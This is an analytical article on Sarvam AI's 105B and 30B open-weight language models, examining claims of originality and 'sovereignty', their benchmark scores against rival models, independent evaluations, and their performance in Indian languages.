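Rao, a public policy consultant, defends Sarvam by comparing an architecture to a floor plan. Two builders can use the same plan, but each must supply the materials and do the work. DeepSeek also borrowed its main ideas, since Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and the mixture of experts goes back to a 1991 paper. Researchers publish such designs partly for others to use.

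This is a good answer to the charge of cloning. The similarities in the configuration file are real, but the file contains no trained parameters, and DeepSeek-V3's parameters would not have fitted the 105B. The file also can't show whether Sarvam trained on answers written by DeepSeek or any other model.

Rao's defence is less convincing as an argument for originality. He cites the tokenizer as Sarvam's independent work, but Sarvam probably adapted it from Gemma 3's. The data work and training runs are stronger examples of Sarvam's own contribution.

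### How "sovereign" the models are

Sarvam and the government call the models "sovereign", by which they broadly mean that India controls the technology and does not depend on foreign suppliers. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other founder, has warned that India could otherwise become a "digital colony", and repeated the warning in November 2026 (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)). An editorial in Shaastra cites, as a reason for concern, a US government order that barred non-Americans from using some critical AI technologies.

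Both Indian and foreign contributions went into the models:

| Part | Indian contribution | Foreign contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Yotta's data centre, with government funding | NVIDIA's H100 chips |
| Training software | Sarvam's data pipelines and reinforcement learning system | NVIDIA's NeMo, Megatron-LM and NeMo-RL libraries |
| Engineers | Sarvam's team | NVIDIA engineers who helped build and speed up the models |
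| Design | Sarvam's choice of sizes and settings | Attention and expert routing from DeepSeek |
| Data | Text that Sarvam collected, selected and generated | Probably much of the general web text and code |
| Weights | Trained from scratch by Sarvam | None known |

Sarvam AI says in its release post that it developed and ran every stage of training in-house, which it calls a core requirement for sovereignty. In the acknowledgements, it thanks NVIDIA for close collaboration and for libraries used in pre-training, alignment and serving. These statements are compatible if Sarvam wrote its own systems on top of NVIDIA's software, but "in-house" then does not mean independent. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in national AI projects, also calls the models sovereign.

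Agarwal and Jain offer the most explicit test of how Indian a model is. Their August 2026 study defines three tiers:

- **Tier 1, fully indigenous:** an Indian organization trained the model from scratch on computing in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data.
- **Tier 2, India-led:** an Indian organization developed the model but may have used foreign cloud computing, foreign training software, or a mixture of Indian and global data.
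- **Tier 3, India-adapted:** an Indian organization adapted a foreign model.

The researchers place both Sarvam models in Tier 1 and, provisionally, BharatGen's Param2. Krutrim-2, from the Indian company Krutrim, is in Tier 2. Varya, a video model that the startup Avataar AI derived from one of Alibaba's, is in Tier 3. They do not assign a tier to the other nine developers in the government's programme.

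The case for Tier 1 is solid on two points, since Sarvam trained the models from scratch and did the computing in India. The share of Indian data is harder to establish because Sarvam has not published it. Agarwal and Jain cite Sarvam's release post for the classification, and acknowledge that terms such as "significant share" are hard to apply without details that developers often keep private. The definitions also overlap, and the models fit Tier 2 as well because Sarvam trained them with American software and a mixture of Indian and global data.

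Both researchers are connected to Sarvam through their employer, the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar and has a partnership with Sarvam to add voice services and fraud alerts to it. This does not make their classification wrong, but it is a reason to seek a second opinion from someone without such a connection.

CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reports another objection, that a model cannot be truly sovereign if anyone can download and modify it. This objection seems weak because India can still run and change its own copies, even though publishing the weights gives up exclusive use of the models.

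A more serious difficulty is that open weights from abroad offer much of the same protection. An Indian ministry could download a Chinese model, run it on servers in India and keep using it even if the developer later withdrew it. Sarvam's project adds experience in training such models, which India would need if foreign companies stopped publishing their weights or neglected its languages. Some of that experience came with help from NVIDIA's engineers, and Sarvam has not said how much it could have done without them.

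Chips are the weakest part of the claim to independence. If the United States restricted chip exports to India, the H100s already there could keep running both models. But Sarvam plans to train much larger models, which would require more chips from NVIDIA or another foreign supplier.

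## Test scores in mathematics, coding and tool use

An Indian ministry or company could run a foreign open-weight model instead of Sarvam's, so the choice depends partly on how well each performs. When it released the models, Sarvam AI published each one's scores on 15 general benchmarks, all in English. The sizes in the table below come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which also describes Artificial Analysis' other tests.

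| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Solve 500 competition problems in mathematics |
| AIME 2025, HMMT, Beyond AIME | Solve harder contest problems; AIME 2025 has 30, with whole numbers as answers |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects; the Pro version has 12,000, with ten options each |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65 percent |
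| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write short programs |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve problems from recent programming contests |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in open-source software so that the project's tests pass |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Arena Hard v2 | Answer difficult user requests better than a reference model, according to an LLM judge |
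| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts that take many web searches |
| Tau2 | Serve a simulated customer with the help of tools, within a company's rules |

Small differences on the shorter tests mean little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model can easily score three points higher or lower by chance on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

### The 105B and its closest rivals

Sarvam compared the 105B with three open-weight models of roughly similar total size. GLM-4.5-Air comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. These are ten of the 14 rows in Sarvam's comparison:

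| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| MMLU | 90.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| IFEval | 84.8 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
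| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

The 105B has the highest score in five of the 14 rows and GPT-OSS-120B in six. The four models score almost the same on MATH-500, where the 105B leads Qwen3-Next by two problems out of 500.

The 105B's clearest strength is tool use. It leads on Tau2, scoring 2.5 points above GPT-OSS-120B and more than 13 above the other two models. It also leads on BrowseComp, where it scores 11.5 points above Qwen3-Next. Sarvam's reinforcement learning included web search and tool use, which may explain these results.

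However, BrowseComp scores depend heavily on the search tools a model gets. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares another new model with its rivals, allowed at most ten searches per question and did not let the models open web pages. Sarvam's release post gives no such limits and does not state whether Sarvam ran the rival models itself or took their scores from other publications. The empty cell for GPT-OSS-120B suggests that Sarvam took at least some of the scores from other publications.

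The 105B model's main weakness in the table is repairing software. It is 12.6 points behind GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified, although it beats that model in all 13 other rows. It seems better at writing contest programs from a complete description, as in LiveCodeBench, than at finding faults in a large body of existing code.

The 17.5-point gap to GPT-OSS-120B on Arena Hard is harder to interpret because the score reflects an LLM judge's preferences, which can depend on style and length as well as correctness. In *JudgeArena* (2026), a study of LLM judges, Arena Hard was the hardest of the English benchmarks for every model compared.

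Sarvam's 105B model uses 10.3 billion active parameters per token, compared with about 5 billion for GPT-OSS-120B and about 3 billion for Qwen3-Next. A company that works mainly in English could therefore get similar scores from GPT-OSS-120B with about half the computation per token.

### The 30B and its closest rivals

Sarvam compared the 30B with seven models. It included Google's Gemma and a Mistral model only "for completeness", since neither was built for reasoning or for working with tools. Another rival, Ai2's OLMo 3.1, has no scores for tool use. The remaining four are the closest in purpose:

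| Benchmark | Sarvam 30B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 94.2 |
| HumanEval | 92.1 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.0 | 73.6 | 80.9 | 78.3 | 75.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | 75.2 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 62.9 |
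| SWE-bench Verified | 34.0 | 59.2 | 22.0 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| BrowseComp | 35.5 | 42.8 | 2.9 | 23.8 | 28.3 |
| Tau2 | 45.7 | 79.5 | 47.7 | 49.0 | 48.7 |

The 30B does not have the highest score in any of the 15 rows of Sarvam's table, but it comes second on LiveCodeBench (behind OLMo 3.1), MMLU-Pro and BrowseComp. On Arena Hard, it scores slightly below Gemma, which does not reason before it answers. Sarvam AI points out that the 30B achieves its results with few active parameters, but it has about as many as most of these rivals (3 to 4 billion) when the output matrix is counted.

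On Tau2, the 30B scores lowest of the five models, a few points behind three of them and 34 points behind GLM-4.7-Flash. This matters because Sarvam built the model to serve customers. In its release post, Sarvam nevertheless describes the score as a sign of "reliable performance across extended interactions". The voice agents on Samvaad may do better or worse than the score suggests, since Sarvam fine-tuned the 30B further for that platform and has not published a Tau2 score for that version.

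Sarvam's table has the 30B at 80.0 on AIME 2025 without tools, but the text has 88.3. Both have 96.7 with tools. The text's figures match those given for the 105B in a nearly identical sentence, so Sarvam probably copied the sentence from one model to the other and forgot to change the number. The 80.0 is the safer figure. It places the 30B fifth of the six models that have a score, while 88.3 would place it fourth.

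### The choice of rivals

The models in the 105B's comparison table were about six to eight months old when it was released. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, when Artificial Analysis ranked it behind DeepSeek R1, according to a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted. Sarvam compared the 30B with more recent models, including GLM-4.7-Flash from January 2026, and it did worse against them than the 105B did against the models in its table.

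A second table compares the 105B model with larger models from the spring of 2025. Sarvam AI calls these "previous-generation" models and argues that comparisons are most useful between models trained with similar resources, because the newest models are trained on much larger clusters with much larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
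|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 55.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 57.6 | 48.9 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| Tau2 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| HLE | 11.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

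These figures support Kumar's statement at the summit that the 105B was about as capable as DeepSeek R1. The 105B beats R1 in five of the nine rows and trails in four, a respectable result for a model with less than a sixth of R1's parameters. But R1's score of 3.2 on BrowseComp is probably due to little or no training in web search, so the 105B's lead there is weak evidence about its reasoning.

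Sarvam argues for comparing its model with similar ones, which is a fair way to judge how efficiently it was trained. That comparison is less helpful to somebody choosing a model in March 2026, who could download newer ones just as freely. *OpenCompass* (2026), a paper on a Chinese evaluation platform, includes six of the benchmarks in Sarvam's tables. The next table compares Sarvam's own figures with those of four models from the paper. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, and the other three came out between December 2025 and February 2026.

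| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Step-3.5-Flash | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.8 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| HLE | 11.2 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 28.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 82.7 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| Average | 69.4 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 79.0 |

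Sarvam and OpenCompass may have run the tests differently, so gaps of a few points are uncertain. On average, the 105B is level with GLM-4.5, which was about eight months old when Sarvam released its models, and well behind the newer models, which are all larger. Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, is the most useful comparison because it uses about as many parameters per token as the 105B, though it stores nearly twice as many. It scores higher than the 105B on all six tests.

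### Questions newer than the training data

A model can do well on a published test because the questions and answers were in its training data. The AIME 2025 and the February 2025 round of HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, both took place before the models' knowledge cutoff of June 2025. The November 2025 round took place after it. The 105B scored 85.8 on both HMMT rounds, and the 30B scored 73.3 in February and 74.2 in November. If the models had mainly memorized the February answers, their November scores should have been lower. The evidence is not conclusive, because the November problems may have been easier. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next both scored about six points higher in November than in February.

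Sarvam AI also ran two tests of its own on questions from early 2026. One used the JEE Main paper from the second shift on 28 January. JEE Main is the national entrance exam for engineering colleges, and the paper has 25 questions each in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The 105B can only read text, so Sarvam had Google's Gemini 3 Pro describe the diagrams in 12 of the 75 questions for it.

| Subject | Questions with diagrams | Right at the first attempt | Right in at least one of two attempts |
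|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 7 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Chemistry | 5 | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Total | 12 | 70 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

Under the exam's usual marking, a right answer earns four marks and a wrong one loses one, so 70 right answers and five wrong ones score 275 out of 300. Only a tiny fraction of candidates score that high. The perfect mathematics result is less surprising because the model also solves most AIME problems, which are harder.

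Gemini's descriptions of the diagrams make the physics score harder to interpret. Interpreting a circuit diagram or a sketch of forces is part of the problem, so a good description can solve some of it for the model, while a poor one can mislead it. Sarvam reports that most of the physics errors were in questions with diagrams. The 63 questions without diagrams are a better test of the model's own ability, and the 105B got at most three of them wrong on its first attempt.

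The other test used a February 2026 contest on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Both models wrote Python solutions to the eight problems, and Sarvam's staff submitted them by hand so the site's tests could check them.

| | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Sarvam 105B | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The contest was in the site's third division, which is for less experienced participants. Python is slow, so a correct method can exceed the time limit, and the models may have failed some problems for this reason. The 105B solved no more problems when given three more attempts, which suggests that the last two were too hard for it or could not be solved in time in Python.

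Both tests are good evidence that the models can solve problems they have not seen. They are much weaker evidence of how Sarvam's models compare with others, because Sarvam published no rival's results on the same questions. Eight programming problems are also too few to measure the difference between the 30B and the 105B.

### Independent results

The most complete outside test in English is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, which the company ran on both models in April 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model gets the same prompts and scoring rules. The index is mainly in English, so it barely measures the models' ability in Indian languages.

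| Larger models | Index | Smaller models | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 30B | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3-30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3-32B | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

Both models came last in their group, although they scored higher than Sarvam-M, which got 8 points. At the end of April, the best open-weight models scored 54 and GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

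The most striking result is for GLM-4.5-Air, which the 105B beats on 13 of 14 tests in Sarvam's table but loses to here. One reason is that the two sets of tests differ. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the evaluator had removed tests such as MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 from the index, because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score and might have seen the questions in training. Sarvam's models do well on those tests. Different test settings may also explain some of the gap, but Sarvam has not published its settings in enough detail to check.

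Artificial Analysis confirmed part of Sarvam's claims about tool use. The 105B scored 25 on its tool-use tests, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20. On GDPval, a set of office tasks from many occupations, the 105B was rated 773 and GLM-4.5-Air 665. On the usual Elo scale, a 108-point lead means winning about 65 percent of direct comparisons.

Both models did much worse on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests models on programming and system administration tasks that they complete by typing commands. The 105B solved 1.5 percent of the tasks and the 30B 2.3 percent, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5 percent. These scores and the SWE-bench results make the 105B a doubtful choice for programming work that takes many steps, even though Sarvam showed it building websites inside Claude Code.

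On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the 105B scored −60 and the 30B −72. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. A model that answered every question and got 20 percent right would score −60. Artificial Analysis attributes both scores to the models' tendency to guess, so anyone using them for facts would benefit from connecting them to a search tool.

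These scores cannot be compared with newer ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests and their weights in June and again later in the year. In November, it had no score for the 105B on the current version. Epoch AI, another independent evaluator, appears to have published no scores for either model.

The American software company Red Hat ran the 30B to check that its 8-bit version works as well as the original, not to reproduce Sarvam's results. Red Hat AI's *sarvam-30b-FP8-dynamic* reports 66.2 percent on MMLU for the original and 66.15 for the 8-bit version, so compression barely changed the score. Sarvam's table gives the original much higher scores, with 85.1 on MMLU and 80.0 on MMLU-Pro, where Red Hat measured 45.7. Red Hat's published command does not put the questions into the chat format that the model learned in post-training, so the 30B probably answered without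 its usual reasoning. For the same reason, its score of 34.2 on following instructions is a poor guide to how it behaves in a chat.

### The gap by August 2026

Agarwal and Jain compared the scores that Indian developers had published with those of the leading models in August 2026. The 105B had the best Indian score on all of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Sarvam 105B | Best "comparable" model | Best frontier model |
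|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | Inkling, 87.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | – | Claude Opus 5, 91.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.7 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol, 82.6 |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | Inkling, 77.1 | Kimi K3, 91.2 |
| HLE | 11.2 | Inkling, 46.0 | Claude Opus 5, 64.7 |

On GPQA Diamond, the 105B got 21 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol about 6 percent. On BrowseComp, one of the two tests on which the 105B had stood out in March, it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by nearly 42 points. Within months, progress by other developers had turned the 105B's lead over models from 2025 into a large deficit.

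Agarwal and Jain also found that Indian models score best on tests that no longer distinguish between strong models. The leading developers they surveyed had stopped reporting MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP. The 105B's score of 98.6 on MATH-500 therefore shows that it is competent in mathematics, but not how close it is to the frontier. GPQA Diamond was also becoming less useful for comparing strong models, and by October GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3 percent on it.

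One weakness of the comparison is that Agarwal and Jain ran no tests themselves, so their figures for Sarvam are the ones it published in March. Their employer is a Sarvam partner, but this matters less here because the results are hardly flattering to Sarvam.

The "comparable" models are also not very close to the 105B in size. Agarwal and Jain chose models with 12 to 50 billion active parameters, while the 105B has 10.3 billion. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has the best score in that group wherever the table lists one. It has about 41 billion active parameters and about 975 billion in total, roughly four and nine times as many as the 105B. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters and 12 billion active, would have been a much closer match, but the study gives only the best score in each group.

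The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is probably exaggerated. Agarwal and Jain label that row "with tools", and a model that can search the web or run code has a large advantage. Sarvam's table marks tool use for AIME but not for this exam, so the 105B's score of 11.2 is most likely a result without tools. The 105B is still far behind Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest score on the exam in the OpenCompass list, at 38.0.

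The study also reports, incorrectly, that no Indian developer had published results for coding tasks that take many steps. Sarvam had reported 45.0 for the 105B and 34.0 for the 30B on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of this kind. The study omitted that test and covered newer ones, such as SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Sarvam had published no results.

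## How well the models handle Indian languages

Sarvam's main claim is that the two models handle Indian languages better than much larger models do. The company's own test strongly supports this. An outside evaluation from October 2026 supports it for open-ended conversation and some translation, but much less for knowledge and reasoning.

### Sarvam's own test, IndiVibe

Sarvam AI built its test, IndiVibe, from 110 English prompts. Fifty are general conversation, and 20 each cover science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. Sarvam translated every prompt into the 22 scheduled languages and prepared each translation in both the language's own script and Latin letters, for a total of 4,840 items. Half of the items are romanized text, which most tests of Indian languages leave out.

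An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3, compared the Sarvam model's answer to each item with another model's for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness (relevance, completeness and correctness) and verbosity. Sarvam considered it unreliable to judge the correctness of, say, a physics answer directly in a language with little training text, so it had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write reference answers in English. Gemini used these only to judge usefulness.

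| | Comparisons won, all prompts | Comparisons won, science, mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 90% | 84% |
| Sarvam 30B | 89% | 87% |

The text of the release post doesn't name the opponents, so the win rates mean little. The 30B has a higher win rate than the 105B on technical prompts, although the 105B did better on every English test of mathematics, science and coding for which Sarvam published both models' results. Sarvam probably compared the two models with different opponents, so their win rates don't show which is better.

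The averages also give a lot of weight to form, since usefulness is only one of the four criteria. A rival model that answers a romanized Tamil question correctly but in Tamil script could win on usefulness and still lose on language and script. Replying in the wrong script is a fault in a chat assistant, but a different one from getting the answer wrong.

Like other translated tests, IndiVibe is weak evidence of what a model knows about India or how well it handles questions phrased the way a Kannada speaker would ask them. All the language versions also use the same 110 prompts, so the test's 4,840 items include far fewer independent questions.

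Sarvam does not report having native speakers review the translations or Gemini's verdicts. Such a review can find many errors that a model misses. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, the paper by Nvidia and AI4Bharat, describes English tests that language models translated and another model checked. Native speakers then read a sample of the translations that had passed and found 73 percent of them valid, ranging from 96 percent in Nepali to 47 percent in Tamil. Common faults were untranslated English terms, mistranslations, and missing or repeated content. Sarvam's translations may be better or worse than these.

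### The evaluation by Nvidia and AI4Bharat

The same paper has the most detailed outside test of Sarvam's models in Indian languages. The researchers ran ten open-weight models through the same software, without giving them worked examples. Most of the tests are translated from English, and the mathematics results cover twelve Indian languages. The table shows six of the models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron.

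| Test | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-30B | Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiVibe, usefulness | 83.0 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 31.4 | 52.2 |
| IndiVibe, fluency | 80.1 | 60.6 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 31.9 | 49.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 72.5 | 59.7 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 58.5 | 88.2 |
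| Indian exam questions (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 78.7 | 90.1 |
| Following instructions (IndicIFEval 1.5) | 82.9 | 45.5 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Translation (WMT24++) | 48.0 | 16.4 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 | 45.1 |

The 105B scores highest of the ten models on three of IndiVibe's four criteria, and is 0.2 points behind Gemma 4 31B on the fourth, fluency. A newer judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer by itself against a rubric, so the 83.0 can't be compared with Sarvam's 90 percent, which is a win rate.

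On IndiVibe, Sarvam's 30B scores twice as high as Qwen3-30B for usefulness, so the 89 percent win rate Sarvam reports is plausible against rivals of that kind. The 30B would not win that often against either Gemma model, because both score well above it.

On science questions, the 105B is 12 points behind Gemma 4 31B, a model less than a third of its size. Both Sarvam models score six or seven points lower on these questions than Sarvam reports for the English version of the test. Nearly all the models score above 90 in mathematics, so those scores barely distinguish them.

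The instruction-following test counts an answer as correct only if it meets every condition in the prompt. The researchers first had to repair the test because one of its checks, which counted how often a letter occurred, silently replaced any letter outside the Latin alphabet with a random Latin one. The check therefore scored answers on a condition that nobody had set. On the repaired test, the 105B scores about two points below Gemma 4 31B. The 30B meets all the conditions in fewer than half of the prompts and ranks last of the ten models.

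#### Why IndiVibe favours Sarvam's models

The evaluation also includes translations of two English tests of open-ended answers, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The same judge scored them, but the models rank differently. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 4 31B scores 4.92 for language quality, the 105B 3.64, Qwen3-30B 3.45 and the 30B 2.88. Sarvam's 30B scores lower than Qwen3-30B on this test, although it has almost twice Qwen3-30B's fluency score on IndiVibe.

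This could be because IndiVibe includes romanized text and languages such as Santali and Bodo, on which a general model may fail completely, which would lower its average. Alternatively, Sarvam's training may suit its own test. Developers often use in-house tests to choose between training runs, and their models can then improve more on those tests than elsewhere. A breakdown of the IndiVibe scores by language and script would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper gives only averages.

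A judge model made by Google might also rate the style of Google's Gemma models more highly. That could have lowered Sarvam's scores on all three tests, but it can't explain why the 105B leads on one and trails on the other two.

#### Which version of the 105B this was

The paper calls the larger model "sarvam-105b-1026" and does not explain the number. It most likely stands for October 2026, since Sarvam AI uses a similar label, 1711, for weights it put into service in November. The neighbouring entries in Sarvam's changelog list no release called 1026, so the evaluators may have received an intermediate version, or they may have labelled whatever Sarvam's service was running in October.

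The March weights may be considerably weaker in conversation. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Sarvam's own Indian-language score rose from 30.1 at the first release to 79.1 with the November weights. The October results are therefore poor evidence about the 105B that people downloaded in March.

The 30B has no such label. Sarvam AI (2026) removed the model from its online chat service in July, so the evaluators must have run it themselves or through another provider, almost certainly with the weights from March.

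### Translation, and the 30B's very low scores

Most of the translation tests use chrF or a close variant, chrF++. These measure how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100. They take little compute and are consistent, but a good translation scores lower if its words differ from the person's. For the Indic Translation Bench, a judge scored the translations instead.

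| Test and direction | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN22 general text, from English | 47.1 | 17.2 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| IN22 general text, into English | 59.2 | 34.4 | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| IN22 conversation, from English | 45.9 | 6.5 | 47.4 | 34.0 |
| IN22 conversation, into English | 54.8 | 12.2 | 58.7 | 53.1 |
| Indic Translation Bench, from English | 81.5 | 2.8 | 58.7 | 10.8 |
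| Indic Translation Bench, into English | 68.5 | 1.1 | 64.4 | 13.9 |

The 105B is slightly behind Gemma 4 31B wherever the score depends on matching a reference, but almost 23 points ahead when a judge scores its translations from English. The 105B may write more natural sentences that differ more from the reference, or the judge may reward a style that Indian readers don't prefer. Native speakers would have to assess the translations to determine which explanation is right.

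The 30B's scores are so low that they probably don't measure its ability to translate. The researchers cite the gap between the two Sarvam models as an example of larger models doing better. But Qwen3-30B is the same size as Sarvam's 30B and scores more than twice as high on most of these tests. The much larger Nemotron 3 Super scores 31 on WMT24++, below Qwen3-30B's 40.

The 30B's scores also suggest that it can understand the languages. It solved 95.5 percent of the mathematics problems, which it had to understand first. Yet it scored only 12.2 when translating everyday conversation into English, its strongest language. Its score in this direction is 22 points lower for conversation than for general text, while the other models in the table drop by between 4 and 6 points.

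Formatting failures would produce such results. Kompella and Mahajan found that the 30B normally writes out its reasoning first, mostly in Latin letters. If the software that ran it left this reasoning in the answer, or cut the model off before it reached the translation, the scorer would compare the reference with the wrong text. A model that translated as well as the 105B but failed this way two times out of three would score between 16 and 19 on WMT24++, close to the 30B's 16.4. The 30B's poor result on following instructions could have the same cause.

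Another model's scores suggest that the software did have trouble with some answers. Muse-Glimmer-30B got 83 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only 15 percent in chemistry on questions from India's engineering entrance exam. No plausible gap in its knowledge would explain the difference. The paper does not discuss formatting failures or show any of the 30B's translations, so this explanation is unconfirmed. A company considering the 30B for translation would do well to try a few dozen sentences before rejecting it on these scores.

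### The evaluators' ties to the models

Neither organization is neutral. Nvidia's engineers helped build Sarvam's models, but Nvidia also competes with Sarvam, since three of the ten models are its Nemotrons.

Both of Sarvam's founders once worked at AI4Bharat and co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the IN22 translation test. IndiVibe is Sarvam's own test. Google's Gemini model judged the open-ended answers, and Google Cloud supports AI4Bharat's Indic LLM-Arena, a public leaderboard on which people judge the answers.

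These ties create competing interests, and the results favour no single party. Nvidia's newest large model leads in mathematics, science and knowledge, but two of the company's three models are among the weakest at translation. The researchers have released the tests and software, so others can repeat the work.

### Knowledge of India

MILU is a collection of questions from Indian exams in ten Indian languages and English. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports removing 3,567 of the questions, most of them incomplete, and repairing another 751. Some of the faulty questions referred to a missing chart. Sarvam's 30B and two Gemma models each scored about 1.5 points higher on the cleaned version, MILU 1.5, than on the original.

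The 105B scores 84.4 on that version, behind Nemotron 3.5 Super, Muse-Glimmer and both Gemma models. The 30B scores 74.7, four points below Qwen3-30B, which is not specialised for Indian languages. All ten models score higher in English than they do on average across the Indian languages.

On IndicQuest, a test of factual knowledge, the models score lower in Indian languages than in English. The 105B falls from about 59 in English to 51, and the 30B from 46 to 37, while Gemma 4 31B falls only from 65 to 62. Despite Sarvam's extra training in Indian languages, the 105B's knowledge is no more accessible in them than Gemma's.

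### Questions to a database

*IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One question is which districts of Chhattisgarh had a rice yield above 828.55 kg per hectare in 1970. The model has to combine three tables, on places, crops and years, and its answer counts only if the query returns the right rows.

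The researchers built 20 databases from Indian public data and wrote the questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Hinglish. The table and column names stayed in English, as they are on the government's data sites. Four models, none of them Sarvam's, averaged 64.6 percent in English. In the other six languages, their average ranged from 51.8 percent in Telugu to 58.3 percent in Hinglish.

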